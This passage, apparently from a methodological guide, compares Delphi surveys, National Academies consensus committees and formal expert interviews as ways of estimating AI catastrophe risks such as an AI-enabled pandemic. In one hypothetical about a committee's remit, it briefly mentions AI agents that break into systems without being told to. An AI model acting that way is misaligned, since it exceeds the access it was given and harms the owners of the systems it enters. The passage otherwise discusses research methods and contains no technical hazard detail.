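The mean fell only because F, G and H lowered their estimates by more points in total than A, B and D raised theirs. The geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the nine answers multiplied together, gives equal weight to equal ratios. It rises from 8.9% to 10.6%, because A tripled her estimate and B more than doubled his. Depending on the statistic used, the panel could therefore be described as less worried, more worried or neither, so these results don't establish that the experts have become less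 worried and more certain.

The narrower range does not show that anyone learned anything either. Suppose all nine experts had ignored the reasons and moved halfway to the median. The median would stay the same because nobody would cross it, but the interquartile range would fall from 15 points to 7.5, and the mean would drop to 13.8% without any new information. In general, if each answer x moves a fraction f of the way to the median M, it becomes x + f(M − x), and its distance from the median is multiplied by 1 − f.

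### When convergence makes the answer better

As Dalkey pointed out, a group's median can change only if somebody moves their estimate across it. A persuasive argument could cause such a change. If E and F read a convincing account of a new safeguard and both lowered their second-round estimates to 6%, the median would fall from 10% to 6%. Whether this was an improvement would depend on whether the safeguard worked.

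A group's mean can improve without any new argument if the better-informed experts change their answers less. Suppose the organisers send back the mean, and a share h of the panel keep their answers while the rest move a fraction f of the way towards it. The group's mean then moves towards the average answer of those who held firm, covering a fraction f × h of the distance. If a third of the panel holds firm and the others move halfway, the mean covers a sixth of the distance. This helps if the people who held firm were closer to the truth than the group as a whole, but makes the answer worse if they were merely stubborn.

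Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, and Rowe and Wright's 1996 results agree. This suggests that the mechanism can work, at least on questions with known answers. Nobody can check whether it works for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the example, expert I may have stayed at 60% because he had seen an unpublished test result, or because he had already defended that figure in public. His rationale is the only clue to which. Organisers should therefore ask experts to explain both their original estimates and why they later changed or kept them.

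Dalkey also found that people's answers moved much more strongly towards the median than towards the correct answer. Answers far from the median tended to change most, and distance from the correct answer had only a weak additional effect. After the second round, the group's error was larger relative to the spread of its answers, and he concluded that the answers had converged too much. A final range will therefore tend to make a panel look more certain than it should, so organisers ought to publish the first-round range beside it.

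### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of consensus is percentage agreement, the share of experts who give similar answers. Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of the studies they reviewed defined consensus this way. For ratings, this is usually the share who choose the top points of a scale. For probabilities, it can be the share within a certain distance of the median. An alternative is the interquartile range. The table applies several plausible rules to the nine experts.

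| Rule for declaring consensus | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of experts within 5 points of the median | 44%: no | 67%: yes |
| At least 75% within 5 points | 44%: no | 67%: no |
| At least 75% within 10 points | 78%: yes | 78%: yes |
| Interquartile range of at most 10 points, using the third and seventh answers | 15: no | 10: yes |
| The same limit, with quartiles halfway to the next answer out | 26.5: no | 15: no |

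The last two rows differ only in how they locate the quartiles of a small sample. Both conventions are in common use, so the choice of software could determine whether this panel had reached consensus. Another flaw of the ten-point band is that it treats 1% and 10% as close, although they differ by a factor of ten. For rare events, it is better to count answers within a certain ratio of the median, such as between half and twice its value.

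Kendall's W measures agreement when experts rank a list of risks. Let m experts rank n risks without ties, and let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks given to risk i. The average of these sums is m(n + 1)/2. If S is the sum of the squared differences between each Rᵢ and this average, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if every expert gives the same ranking and 0 if all the risks have the same rank sum. Suppose three experts rank risks X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, XZY and YXZ. The rank sums are 4 for X, 6 for Y and 8 for Z, so S is 8 and W is 96/216, or 0.44. W measures only agreement about order, so it can be 1 even if one expert puts the top risk at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how much experts agree. If 272 experts ranked ten risks, a W of 0.05 would be far higher than chance would explain, but it would indicate very little agreement.

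### How a threshold creates or removes consensus

Real studies are as sensitive to these choices as the example. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, the same people rated treatment goals on scales of different lengths. On the five-point scale, 15 goals reached consensus at a threshold of 60% agreement and none did at 90%. On the nine-point scale, the number varied only between 11 and 18. Schifano and Niederberger point out that studies comparing scales have counted more points as agreement on a longer scale, which can make consensus easier to reach.

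DELPHISTAR would contain different items if its threshold were different. Niederberger and colleagues accepted an item if at least 75% of respondents gave it one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. In the last round, 42 of 56 experts, exactly 75%, supported including a diagram of the Delphi process, so it was accepted. Information on how organisers handled refusals and drop-outs received 41 votes and was rejected. Gattrell and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for ACCORD, and at least 14 of DELPHISTAR's 38 accepted items had less support than that when they passed.

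No consensus threshold is correct in itself. Organisers should choose one before the first round, explain the choice and publish the full distribution of answers so that readers can apply their own. For a probability of catastrophe, it may be better not to declare consensus, because a sponsor deciding how much to spend on protection will learn more from the nine estimates than from a statement that the panel agreed.

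### Stability and when to stop

Stability means that answers have stopped changing much, whether or not the experts agree. A panel that divides evenly between 2% and 30% and stays there is stable. Its organisers should stop and report the split, because further rounds might only force a consensus, as Rowe and Wright warn. Some variants, such as the policy Delphi, aim to map disagreement rather than reduce it. Organisers also have to measure stability person by person. In the worked example, the median did not move, but six of the nine experts changed their answers.

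Agreement can also be unstable. An ACCORD item on reporting patient and public involvement won 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76% in the third. Gattrell and colleagues accepted an item only if it reached 80% in at least two rounds, so this one failed. Niederberger and colleagues accepted items as soon as they reached the threshold and did not ask about them again. Of their 38 items, 21 passed in the first round, before the panel had seen any feedback, so for those items the study was in effect an ordinary survey.

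Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough. In one experiment they review, the quality of estimates rose until the fourth round, while in another, accuracy rose until the third and then fell. Fixing the number of rounds in advance lets experts know how much work they are taking on and prevents organisers from continuing until they get the consensus they want. Stopping when answers are stable avoids a pointless round. Organisers can combine both approaches by setting a maximum of three rounds and stopping earlier if, for instance, fewer than 10% of experts change their answers materially.

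In a real-time Delphi, experts answer online and see the group's results immediately, without separate rounds. Schifano and Niederberger report that comparisons with the classic form found no significant difference in overall results, although one analysis suggests that experts in real-time studies revise their answers less often and, when they do, move more towards the group's mean.

### Combining the final answers

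Rowe and Wright recommend giving every expert equal weight. Organisers rarely have enough past forecasts to identify the best forecasters, whose answers would otherwise merit more weight. Experts' ratings of their own competence are an unreliable substitute. Dalkey could not use them to identify a more accurate subgroup, although a question's average self-rating did indicate how accurate the group's answer was. Average self-ratings can therefore help readers identify questions on which the whole panel is unsure.

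Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but a sponsor who thinks that any of the nine experts could be right should not ignore expert I, whose answer of 60% counts in the mean. For catastrophic risks, the median and the mean can support very different policies, so organisers should publish both.

### Biases that the procedure introduces

The median in the feedback can anchor panelists' answers even if it is wrong. A 1938 study that Sackman cites shows how strongly a supplied number can influence answers. McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Without any information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to a million. People who saw the true past figures mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000, while those who saw inflated figures mostly answered between 160,000 and 180,000. Relative to the size of the answers, the false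 figures produced about as much agreement as the true ones.

Experts are probably anchoring on the median if they move closer to it without citing a new fact or argument. Organisers can reduce anchoring by sharing the experts' reasons and collecting new estimates before revealing any statistics. Dalkey suggested telling people only where they stood in the group, for example that 80% of answers were lower, so that they had no precise figure to aim for. With a large panel, organisers could measure the effect by withholding the median from a random half.

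Announcing that the panel has nearly reached consensus may add to the pressure to conform. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, participants were more likely to move towards the group when they learned that agreement exceeded 75%. Below that level, some seemed to deliberately vote against the majority.

**The organisers' power.** Organisers write the questions, merge the suggestions and decide which reasons the panel sees, so they can push results towards their own views without noticing. Gattrell and colleagues' steering committee overruled its panel by unanimously restoring a failed item on patient involvement, arguing that such involvement was essential in many consensus exercises. Readers can judge that decision because the article reports the votes and the committee's reasons. Bias is harder to detect when a summary leaves out an inconvenient argument. Organisers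 should publish the questionnaire and feedback from every round, and have someone with no stake in the result compare the summaries with the original comments.

**Dissenters may drop out.** They may tire of defending their views against the majority and leave, which makes the remaining panel look more united. If expert I left after the first round, the second-round mean would be 10.4% instead of 15.9%, and the highest estimate would be 25% instead of 60%, even though the other experts' answers would be the same. Drop-out can be substantial. The DELPHISTAR panel shrank from 91 people to 56 over three rounds, although the ACCORD panel fell only from 58 to 51.

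Organisers can compare the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. They should also recalculate the final result including the last answers of those who left. Dissenters who stay may also change their answers to match the majority. Sackman suspected that some did so to spare everyone another round, and fixing the number of rounds in advance removes that incentive.

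**Shallow answers.** Sackman took part in a Delphi study whose director said its 207 questions should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question, and told the director that he had no confidence in his answers. Even among the Delphi experts on the DELPHISTAR panel, only about a third described their answers as considered, while about half said they had answered partly by intuition.

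Hurried experts may choose the middle of a scale or follow the majority, which makes agreement look stronger than it is. Warning signs include very short completion times, long runs of identical answers and empty comment boxes. Dalkey's students were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds per question, but he warned against applying this to harder forecasts. The obvious remedy is to ask fewer questions, since even ten questions at ten minutes each take an expert 100 minutes per round. Organisers with a longer list can divide it among experts according to their knowledge, or pay them for their time.

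**Weak accountability.** Anonymity protects experts who hold unpopular views, but also careless and self-interested ones. Sackman complained that nobody answers for a Delphi result, since the director can attribute it to the panel and each expert can blame the others. He also expected panels to exaggerate the importance of their own fields. In AI, this could raise estimates of the technology's power and its dangers.

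Organisers can name the participants while keeping their individual answers confidential. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming experts who consent and suggests publishing their qualifications, which can help to disclose conflicts of interest. Organisers can also add a few questions that events will settle within a year, such as whether a model will reach a certain score on a public test, and later send each expert a private record of how accurate their forecasts were. This gives even anonymous participants a reason to answer carefully.

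## Running a fact-finding committee, from commission to published report

In a National Academies consensus study, the sponsor, the Academies, the committee and outside reviewers each control part of the process, whereas the organisers of a Delphi study control its questions, feedback and final summary. *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), the Environmental Protection Agency's reprint of Academies booklets, gives the most detailed account of this division. The NRC is the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm. The booklet for committee members dates from 2005, but the Academies still describe the same main steps.

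| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of task and budget | Staff and the sponsor draft them; the governing board's executive committee approves them | The agreed statement |
| Membership | The Academies | Names and short biographies |
| Gathering evidence | The committee, with help from staff | Open sessions and a public file of submissions |
| Deliberation and drafting | The committee | Who attended and which topics they discussed |
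| Review | Reviewers comment, the committee responds, a monitor recommends sign-off and the Office of Peer Review grants it | Reviewers' names, after release |
| Release | The Academies | The report, but no drafts or review comments |

### Commissioning the study

The sponsor has the most influence while drafting the statement of task with Academies staff, before the fact-finding committee exists. The executive committee, which includes the presidents of the three Academies, then considers whether the question is important and whether there is enough scientific knowledge to answer it. It often changes the draft and occasionally turns a project down.

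A committee may later find that its task is too narrow. For example, members studying how criminals use AI in cyberattacks might decide they also need to cover AI agents that break into systems without being told to. They can ask the executive committee to change the task, although the booklet warns that people chosen for one question may be the wrong people for another. Under the National Academies' current principles, all the sponsors must also agree to any substantive change, so a sponsor who wants to keep an awkward subject out of the report can block it.

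Peter Blair, then a senior National Research Council executive, wrote in *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (2006) that consensus studies took 18 months on average. He added that government procurement often took six to nine months before a study could start. Committees have finished urgent reports faster, taking about six months each for reports on counter-terrorism and American competitiveness, and one month for a report on climate science. The Academies funded the two six-month studies with endowment or foundation money, so they did not have to wait for a government contract.

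Prices are harder to find. Richard Rowberg, who worked at the Academies and at two research bodies that served Congress, recalls in *How Did the Reports of OTA, the Congressional Research Service* (2016) that Academies studies were the most expensive of the three, even though committee members worked for free. POGO puts the cost of the 2021 study of oversized drug vials at $1.2 million, but this single case may not be typical.

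### Gathering the evidence

At its first meeting, the committee plans the study and lists the information it needs. Staff then arrange for experts to brief it, usually over the next two or three meetings. The Academies have no laboratories, so the committee works mainly from published research, testimony and written submissions.

Any meeting that an outsider attends, even by telephone, counts as a data-gathering meeting and is normally open to the public. The Academies try to announce it 14 days ahead. Written material from outsiders goes into a file that anyone can inspect. The Academies can close a session in which the committee will hear classified, proprietary or personal information.

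A committee on AI risks would probably need this exception to hear about developers' internal test results. A company might describe an unreleased model in a closed session, but readers of the report could not check the company's claims. A committee that relied only on public sessions would risk describing models that the companies had already replaced.

### From closed discussion to a signed text

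Only members and Academies staff attend the closed meetings. Within ten days of each one, the Academies post a summary that lists the topics discussed but not what anyone argued. Members are not allowed to brief the sponsor on tentative conclusions. An early briefing could commit them to a position they later want to abandon, and critics could say that the sponsor had approved the text.

According to Rowberg, the chair assigns chapters to members, and staff help assemble them. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) worked from preliminary drafts in which staff had combined members' text with material from presentations and discussions. Members went through the drafts at their third and fourth meetings, and many times in between, until they agreed. Whoever writes the first draft of a chapter has considerable influence, because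 colleagues who know the subject less well may not notice its mistakes.

Reports typically contain findings, conclusions and recommendations. A finding states what the evidence shows, for example that novices in one trial completed more laboratory steps with an AI model than without it. A conclusion interprets the findings, for example that current models could help some untrained people work with dangerous viruses. A recommendation tells a particular body what to do in response. The National Academies ask reviewers to check that each recommendation is within the power of the body it addresses.

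Members reach agreement by rewording a claim until nobody objects. They may add a condition, cite another study or replace "shows" with "suggests". This often improves the text. For example, a member who doubts that AI helps novices make weapons can still accept a precise account of what happened in one trial, and the report then claims no more than the trial supports.

Risk studies are harder because the available evidence doesn't fully answer the question. The booklet tells committees to distinguish conclusions based on scientific evidence from those based on informed judgment, and to state and justify their assumptions. It also warns them not to weaken their analysis to reach unanimity, since explaining a disagreement may be more useful than a very limited joint conclusion.

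A member who still disagrees can write a dissent. The older review guidelines that EPA reprinted allow up to 5,000 words in an appendix, which the introduction and table of contents must mention. They also say the dissent must stay within the statement of task and must not misrepresent the majority. The current guidelines for reviewers don't mention dissents, so a sponsor should ask whether these limits still apply. Dissents are rare. This may be because members usually persuade one another, but members may also accept vaguer wording to avoid the extra unpaid work of a dissent and having to oppose colleagues in public.

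### How 2% and 30% become "cannot be ruled out"

Suppose a sponsor asks a committee of 12 how likely it is that someone will use AI to cause a pandemic by 2030. Six members privately think the probability is about 2%, because the laboratory work is difficult and few people would try. The other six think it is about 30%, because they expect AI models to remove most of the difficulty of the laboratory work.

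The first draft calls the risk "substantial". Members who put the probability at 2% object that no published study supports that word. Somebody proposes "low", but members who put it at 30% refuse to sign a report that says so. The committee then tries "uncertain but potentially serious", and drops it after one meeting because a member asks what it means. The members finally agree to write that "an AI-enabled pandemic by 2030 cannot be ruled out on current evidence".

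All 12 members can sign this sentence because it is true whether the probability is 2% or 30%. It would also be true at 0.01%, so readers learn almost nothing about the size of the risk. They also do not learn that the committee was split, or why.

The missing numbers could change a decision. Without them, officials could quote the committee's sentence to support or oppose the same programme. Suppose the pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a $50 billion programme would halve its probability. If the probability is 2%, the programme removes one percentage point of risk and prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, which is less than it costs. If the probability is 30%, it prevents an expected loss of $150 billion, three times its cost.

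In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The committee could instead have written that six members put the probability near 2% and six near 30%, and that they disagreed mainly about how much laboratory skill AI can replace. That would give the sponsor both numbers and a question for further research. A sponsor can make this outcome more likely by requiring, in the statement of task, that the committee give a range of probabilities and, if members disagree, report how their estimates divide and why. Reviewers check whether the committee has addressed every part of its task, so they would have grounds to reject "cannot be ruled out" as an answer.

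### Outside review and release

Once every member is satisfied with the draft, it goes to independent reviewers whose names the committee does not know. They receive the complete text and the statement of task, and the National Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. They also check that the committee has admitted any gaps in the evidence and has said which conclusions depend mainly on value judgments or its own collective opinion. According to the older guidelines, the most common fault in drafts is inadequate support for conclusions and recommendations.

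The committee must answer the comments but may reject them. One or two monitors, who are outside experts acting as referees, decide whether the answers and the revised draft are adequate. They can ask for more changes or recommend sign-off, which the Academies' Office of Peer Review then grants or withholds. All committee members must approve the revised draft. After sign-off, nobody can make more than minor editorial corrections.

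Under the National Academies' principles, some kinds of content may need additional internal review at this stage, including original data collection, modelling and recommendations about budgets or the organisation of government. A committee that wants to poll outside experts about AI risks should therefore raise this with staff early.

The Academies send the finished report to the sponsor first, to Congress almost at the same time, and then release it to the public. Committee members, usually led by the chair, brief officials and sometimes testify. The Academies do not revise a published report when the science changes, so an update requires a new request and new money. That is awkward for AI, where a finding about what models cannot do may be out of date within months.

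### What face-to-face discussion does to judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Torrance gave problems to American bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. The crews nearly always adopted the right answer when the pilot had it, but less often when the gunner did. A committee has no formal ranks below the chair, but a famous computer scientist may have a similar advantage over a young researcher who runs the relevant tests.

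People also follow majorities. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. On some questions, several actors first gave the same wrong answer. People answering alone almost never made a mistake, but participants who heard the actors repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and about three-quarters of them did so at least once. When one actor gave the correct answer, these errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Participants also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

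Asch's participants were strangers who could see the right answer for themselves. Members of an AI committee know less about the right answer, so they have better reasons to take colleagues' opinions seriously, and those who change their minds are not always conforming. The experiments still suggest two precautions: the chair can collect written estimates before the first discussion, and the Academies can avoid appointing only one person who holds a minority view.

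A group may also fail to use what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When everyone had read all the information, 83% of groups picked the candidate with the most good qualities. In other groups, the researchers gave each student only some of the information, so the best candidate looked worse than a rival until the students combined what they knew. Fewer than a quarter of these groups picked the best candidate, because they talked mostly about facts they had all read.

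Arithmetic explains part of this result. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all 12 members of a committee know the fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. If only one member knows it, the chance is 30%. On an AI committee, everybody may have read the same safety report, while only the virologist knows that a supposedly difficult laboratory step has become easy. Chairs can reduce the problem by asking each member what they know that the others probably do not.

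Discussion can also make a group more extreme, which psychologists call polarisation. In an experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969), French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after talking about him in groups, and their negative attitudes towards Americans became more negative. One explanation is that a group with a shared leaning hears more arguments for its own side. If ten of 12 committee members arrive worried about AI, they may leave more worried without any new evidence. Including members with opposing views reduces this danger but makes a joint text harder to write. Members' private views can even become more extreme while the text they write becomes more cautious, since any member can object to strong wording.

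### What the institution adds

Even perfect discussions would leave some distortions, most importantly because the sponsor helps choose the question. A committee asked how an agency can adopt AI safely has little room to conclude that the agency should not adopt it, and reviewers are supposed to object if the report goes beyond its task. The executive committee can reject a loaded question, but it is less likely to notice when a reasonable question leaves out the most important risk.

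The Academies also have a strong incentive to be cautious, because their reports have to withstand attacks from critics. A sentence that turns out to be too alarming may embarrass the Academies for years, whereas few people will remember one that was too vague. Rowberg, who knew the process from the inside, thought compromise could hide differences between members that would have revealed the strengths and weaknesses of each option. He thought this happened more with economic and regulatory questions than with technical ones.

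Finally, a committee can defend a published study more easily than a member's experience. Relying on published studies helps keep anecdotes out of the report, but it favours risks that researchers have already studied. Academics can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice and publish the results, but they cannot easily test how an AI system would behave if it controlled part of a power grid. A report may therefore cover the first danger in much more detail than the second, and readers could mistake the amount of evidence for the size of the risk.

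### How far the safeguards help

Outside review can catch some of a committee's mistakes. Reviewers did not attend the meetings, so they have no loyalty to the chair or to a hard-won compromise, and they can spot a conclusion that the evidence does not support. A reviewer with different expertise may also supply a fact that the committee missed. But reviewers see only the text, so they cannot tell that a member kept quiet about a doubt, or that the private estimates ranged from 2% to 30%. Review may even encourage vague wording, because a committee needs hardly any evidence to write "cannot be ruled out", while a numerical estimate invites many objections.

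A better argument for a committee is that its members can question the evidence and one another. If a company scientist claims that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, another member can ask how many attempts the model had and whether the testers had removed its safeguards. In a Delphi study, that exchange might take two rounds or never happen. Committee members may also discover that they disagreed only about what a word meant.

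Discussion works well when someone can demonstrate the right answer. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with about 75% of groups. A committee could correct a misread study or a faulty calculation in the same way. But no member can demonstrate the probability of a catastrophe in 2030, so status and persistence have more influence when the committee discusses it.

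The committee's published reasons are another advantage over an anonymous poll, because readers can follow the argument, check the references and look up everyone who signed. But the report is credited to the whole committee, usually without saying who wrote each chapter. Drafts and deliberations stay confidential after release, so outsiders can't find out who changed their mind or what persuaded them. A well-documented Delphi study shows more about how its experts' estimates changed, though less about who the experts are. The signatures also do little to correct a bad statement of task, since they show only that the members stand by their answer to the question they were given.

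### Rapid expert consultations

The Academies introduced a faster format, the rapid expert consultation, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A standing committee of 27 experts first met on 11 March 2020, and its first consultation, on severe illness in young adults, is dated three days later. The Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2022) lists 11 consultations by 8 April and 15 by the following January. They answered questions such as how long the virus survives on surfaces, on which the committee published an update after 12 days. This would be impossible with a consensus study.

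The committee could answer in three days partly because the questions were narrow, the experts were already in place and the reviewers worked on a shortened schedule. A sponsor who starts without a standing group will probably need longer.

The National Academies now offer the format for urgent, narrowly focused questions and exclude consensus findings, conclusions and recommendations from it. The text presents its authors' views, whereas a consensus report also represents the institution's position. For example, *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (Ghani, Langston and colleagues, 2025) has four named authors, who took responsibility for the content and drew on advice from 14 other experts. The National Academies thanked five reviewers but noted that the reviewers had not seen the final draft or been asked to endorse its conclusions.

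The ban on recommendations leaves some room for advice. Ghani and colleagues' title includes the word "strategies", and the programme that produced the document aims to give officials "actionable guidance". The main drawback is that a sponsor gets the judgment of a few people, with no larger committee to challenge it before review and no joint position that the Academies will defend.

The National Academies' definition also requires a topic that "can be supported by a body of evidence". An agency could reasonably commission a rapid consultation on what published trials show about novices who use AI models in a laboratory. The probability of an AI-enabled pandemic by 2030 would be a poor topic, because four authors working quickly would have no more data than a full committee and fewer colleagues to question their guesses.

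## Interviewing experts one at a time

When experts are interviewed alone, no majority or senior colleague can override them. In exploratory interviews, researchers find out what the issues are, such as which routes from AI to disaster an expert takes seriously and why. These interviews often take less than an hour, and the questions follow from the conversation. In formal elicitation interviews, researchers draw out a probability distribution for a quantity they have already defined. These interviews follow a written protocol and can take a full working day.

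### What exploratory interviews find

Researchers often use exploratory interviews to prepare for a later stage of research, such as the first round of a Delphi study. Before their study, Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while completing the draft questionnaire, and changed the severity thresholds as a result.

A study can also consist only of interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The main topic was whether AI will take over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe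 and urgent risks from AI.

A questionnaire could have produced that count but would have revealed less about the reasons. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and in 17, that laws and institutions would fall behind. Someone with the first worry might want better protection against particular dangers such as cyberattacks, while someone with the second might want slower progress.

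The interviews also help explain why groups disagree. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student said that academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said their leaders encouraged the discussion, and some said that academics who believe in these scenarios tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics said that companies exaggerate to please investors. The disagreement could therefore come from differences in evidence, social pressure or self-selection.

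Participants can also object to the question. One company researcher disliked the idea that self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, and expected gradual change. A form that asked for the year of the intelligence explosion would not have recorded this objection. In *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks of phthalates*, a study of chemicals used in plastics, experts complained that a questionnaire was hard to interpret and gave them no room to explain their answers.

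### How a formal interview works

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has run formal interviews with experts on climate and energy since the 1990s. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he explains the procedure using the example of a colleague's drive to the airport. The interviewer first defines the quantity to be estimated as the driving time if the colleague leaves now, in normal traffic, with no ice storms or major accidents.

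Next, the expert reviews the evidence, so that the answers do not depend on whatever comes to mind first. For interviews about deaths from fine-particle pollution, EPA (2020) sent experts a briefing book in advance, and each interview lasted six to eight hours. Morgan often has experts sort cards that name possible influences on the quantity, first by strength and then by how much uncertainty each one adds. He also brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often the expert explains why it is unreliable, and the interviewer learns something not in the literature.

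The interviewer also warns the expert about overconfidence. Morgan cites 21 studies, totaling more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time but missed it more often. Physicists have the same problem. For over two decades, the margins of error on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's best measurement.

A warning alone is unlikely to fix this, so the interviewer also asks for the extremes before the middle to guard against anchoring. In Morgan's illustration, the colleague first says the drive takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and he raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, the probabilities of several times in between, and finally a best estimate. The interviewer should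 also check that the answers are consistent.

These steps are widely used, but the evidence for them is thin. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review that included new experiments, found little empirical support for almost any choice of elicitation method.

### An AI example

A catastrophe either happens by 2030 or does not, so an expert can give a single probability for it but not a distribution over possible values. A formal interview is better suited to a measurable quantity that affects this probability. The imaginary committee that split between 2% and 30% on an AI-enabled pandemic disagreed mainly about how much laboratory skill AI can replace. An interviewer could describe a planned trial in which 200 people with no laboratory training try to grow a harmless virus within eight weeks, helped by a named AI model, and ask a virologist what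 percentage will succeed.

After reviewing earlier trials with the interviewer, the virologist puts the highest plausible result at 30%. The interviewer asks her to imagine that the true result was 40% and to explain how that could have happened. She realises that the model might diagnose failed cultures from photographs, and raises her maximum to 50%. Her minimum is 5% at first. When the interviewer asks how the result could be lower, she thinks of a bad batch of cells and lowers it to 2%.

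She then gives a 25% chance that the result will be below 10%, a 40% chance that it will exceed 20% and a 15% chance that it will exceed 30%. As a check, the interviewer asks for the chance of a result between 10% and 30%. The expert says 70%, but her other answers leave only 60%. She reconsiders and settles on 60%. Finally, she gives a best estimate of 15%.

| Share of novices who succeed | Probability that the result is no higher |
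|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 100% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the mean is 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 15 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.15 × 40, or 19%. This is higher than her best estimate because her range extends further above that estimate than below it. She also gives a 15% chance that more than 30% of novices would succeed. A government that would tighten safeguards in that case needs to know this probability, which can't be worked out from her best estimate alone.

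### Morgan's conditions, and his case against forced agreement

Morgan's 2014 article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, discusses when such interviews are sensible. In his talk on the same material, Morgan says elicitation should not be used as a cheap substitute for research. He considers it justified when a decision must be made before the research can be finished and there are people who can make predictions about the topic, which even very knowledgeable people cannot always do. He is more doubtful that such people exist when the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour. Experts must also answer in numbers, because they interpret words such as "likely" differently. The lowest probabilities that members of an EPA science advisory committee would call "likely" differed by a factor of about 10,000.

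The virologist's question meets these conditions fairly well, but the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2030 does not, because the answer depends heavily on what attackers, companies and governments do.

Even on a question of physics, experts can disagree almost completely. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Zickfeld, Levermann, Morgan and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 leading climate scientists about the ocean current that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. They spent two years refining a 60-page interview protocol, and most interviews took five to seven hours. One question asked how likely the current was to collapse, or to pass the point of no return, by 2100 at different levels of warming. Three experts considered a collapse impossible this century. For six degrees of warming, four put the probability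 at 50% or more, including two who said 90%.

All 12 experts expected the current to weaken as greenhouse gases increased. A committee could have signed a statement saying so without revealing how deeply its members disagreed about whether the current would collapse.

Zickfeld and colleagues also found that two experts had given rather low probabilities of collapse in one part of the interview and higher ones in another. Both answers could be consistent, because a collapse could become unavoidable before 2100 and finish later. When the researchers contacted them, one expert could not easily reconstruct his thinking and the other sent no corrections. Interviewers should check for apparent inconsistencies during the interview.

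Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's distribution separately. If experts have different theories of how something works, their average may represent nobody's view. Averages can also produce absurd results when they feed into a larger calculation. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts at an AI-assisted attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and another expects two attempts, each with a 5% chance. Both expect 0.1 successful attacks. But multiplying the averages, 51 attempts and a 2.55% chance, gives 1.3 successful attacks, 13 times what either expert expects.

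Counting how many experts hold each view does not help either. Morgan chooses experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the number from each school reflects his choices. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, notes more generally in its guidance that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that it is correct.

Morgan's other objection is that agreement may hide uncertainty. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, he reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, may often have produced narrower ranges than its authors would have given individually. He advised the panel to interview its authors separately before they sought consensus. A narrower range may be justified if the authors learned from one another, but nobody can tell whether it is without those earlier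 interviews.

An official who sees 12 distributions may simply pick a favourite, but a sponsor may not need an average to make a single decision. In the earlier example, a $50 billion programme would halve the risk of a $1 trillion pandemic, so it breaks even if the probability of the pandemic is 10%. If the experts' estimates are all above 10%, or all below it, their disagreement does not affect the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides, officials need to know why, and they cannot learn that from an average.

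### Cooke's method: weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a risk researcher at Delft University of Technology, does combine experts' distributions, but gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the researchers know or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained *Salmonella*? The answer was 200.

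For each question, experts give a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value with a 50% chance and an upper value with a 95% chance. These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest. If sᵢ is the share of true values that fall in band i, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of questions, the mismatch is

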